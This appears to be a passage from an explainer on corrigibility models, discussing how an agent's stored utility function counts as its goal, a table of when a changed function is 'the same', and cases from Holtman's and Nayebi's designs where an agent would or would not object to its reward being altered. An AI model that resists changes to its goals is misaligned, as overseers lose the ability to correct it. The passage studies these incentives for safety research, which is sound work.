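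If modellers could choose any interpreter, they could read any pattern as any function, even the scratches on the robot's casing. So the interpreter has to be the one the machine uses to make decisions. One way to test this is to change the pattern and see what the machine does. If changing the score for a clean room from 1 to −1 produces a robot that skilfully makes rooms dirty, the pattern was acting as its goal. Draining the battery also changes what the robot does, but doesn't make it skilful at something else. The simple vacuum cleaner that only drives and turns may have no part that passes the test.

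A model also needs a rule for when a changed pattern still counts as the same goal. Comparing the bits, the function they represent and the robot's choices can give different answers:

| Change | Same bits? | Same function? | Same choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot copies the bits to a new chip and reads them there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It compresses them without loss and adds a decoder | No | Yes | Yes, if decoding takes no extra time |
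| It rounds every score to save space | No | Usually not | Except where options score nearly the same |
| It swaps every 0 and 1, and the interpreter swaps them back | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone changes the interpreter but not the chip | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| It doubles every score | No | No | Yes |

The first row depends on which chip the robot reads. A backup in a drawer has no effect on the robot's decisions. A copy inside a second robot affects that robot's decisions, but Holtman's model treats the copy as part of the rest of the world, because only the first robot's function has its own place in the state. The first robot might therefore have no reason to protect the copy.

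The interpreter's row shows a gap in any model that puts only the stored function inside the world. Someone could give the robot a different goal by changing the interpreter, without changing anything stored on the chip. Holtman suggests moving more of the agent's decision-making machinery into the stored part of the state, and expects the same kind of proof to work. The stored part would then include most of the agent, and the model would no longer separate the goal from the planning.

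Doubling the scores is harmless only if the robot doubles all of them. In Nayebi's design, multiplying the task utility by 100 and leaving the other four unchanged would make the task outweigh deference. Adding 1 to every step's score can also change the robot's choices, because it gives the robot a new reason to keep running.

Holtman's rule for breaking ties keeps these questions out of the proof. Holtman leaves open, among other problems, how to reason about looser kinds of equivalence between agents in worlds where they might lose their functions. If the penalty of 10,000 for changing the function compares bits, the agent will refuse to compress its function even when the compression is perfect and saves memory. If the penalty compares functions, the agent has to work out whether two pieces of code always give the same scores, and no program can do that for every pair.

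Comparing choices is easier, but the answer depends on which choices the agent expects to face. In one of Holtman's simulations, the car factory's agent doesn't object if the reward for an electric car rises from 1 to 1.5 before the button press, because petrol cars, at 2 each, are still worth more. Suppose someone later adds a line that makes 15 electric cars per step. The original function values them at 15 and ten petrol cars at 20, so the agent should keep making petrol cars. The altered function values the electric cars at 22.5, so the agent switches. An agent with the perfect foresight Holtman assumes would have counted this loss and refused the change, but one that didn't expect the new line would have had no reason to object.
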